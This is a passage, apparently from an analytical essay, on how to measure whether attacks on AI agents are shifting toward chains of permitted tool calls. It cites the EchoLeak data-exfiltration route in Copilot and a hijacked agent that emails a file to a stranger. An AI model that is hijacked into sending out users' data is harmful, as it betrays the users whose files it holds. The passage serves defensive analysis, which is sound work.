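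The share of attacks with several steps could rise whether or not defenses are improving. Phone exploits grew longer partly because defenses had improved, and each additional flaw was hard to find. A chain of permitted tool calls can be just as long but take little effort if the agent combines the tools by itself. Counting steps is therefore useful only if researchers also measure the time or money each step took.

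The fix an attack requires can also suggest whether attackers are moving toward steps the agent is permitted to take. Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak used to send data out without making Copilot much less useful, so the next attacker had to find a new one. If a hijacked agent reads a file and emails it to a stranger with tools it is meant to have, the provider may have to restrict work that users want done to stop the attack. A provider could record which kind of fix each confirmed hijack required. If more and more of them required removing useful abilities, attackers would probably be shifting to permitted steps.
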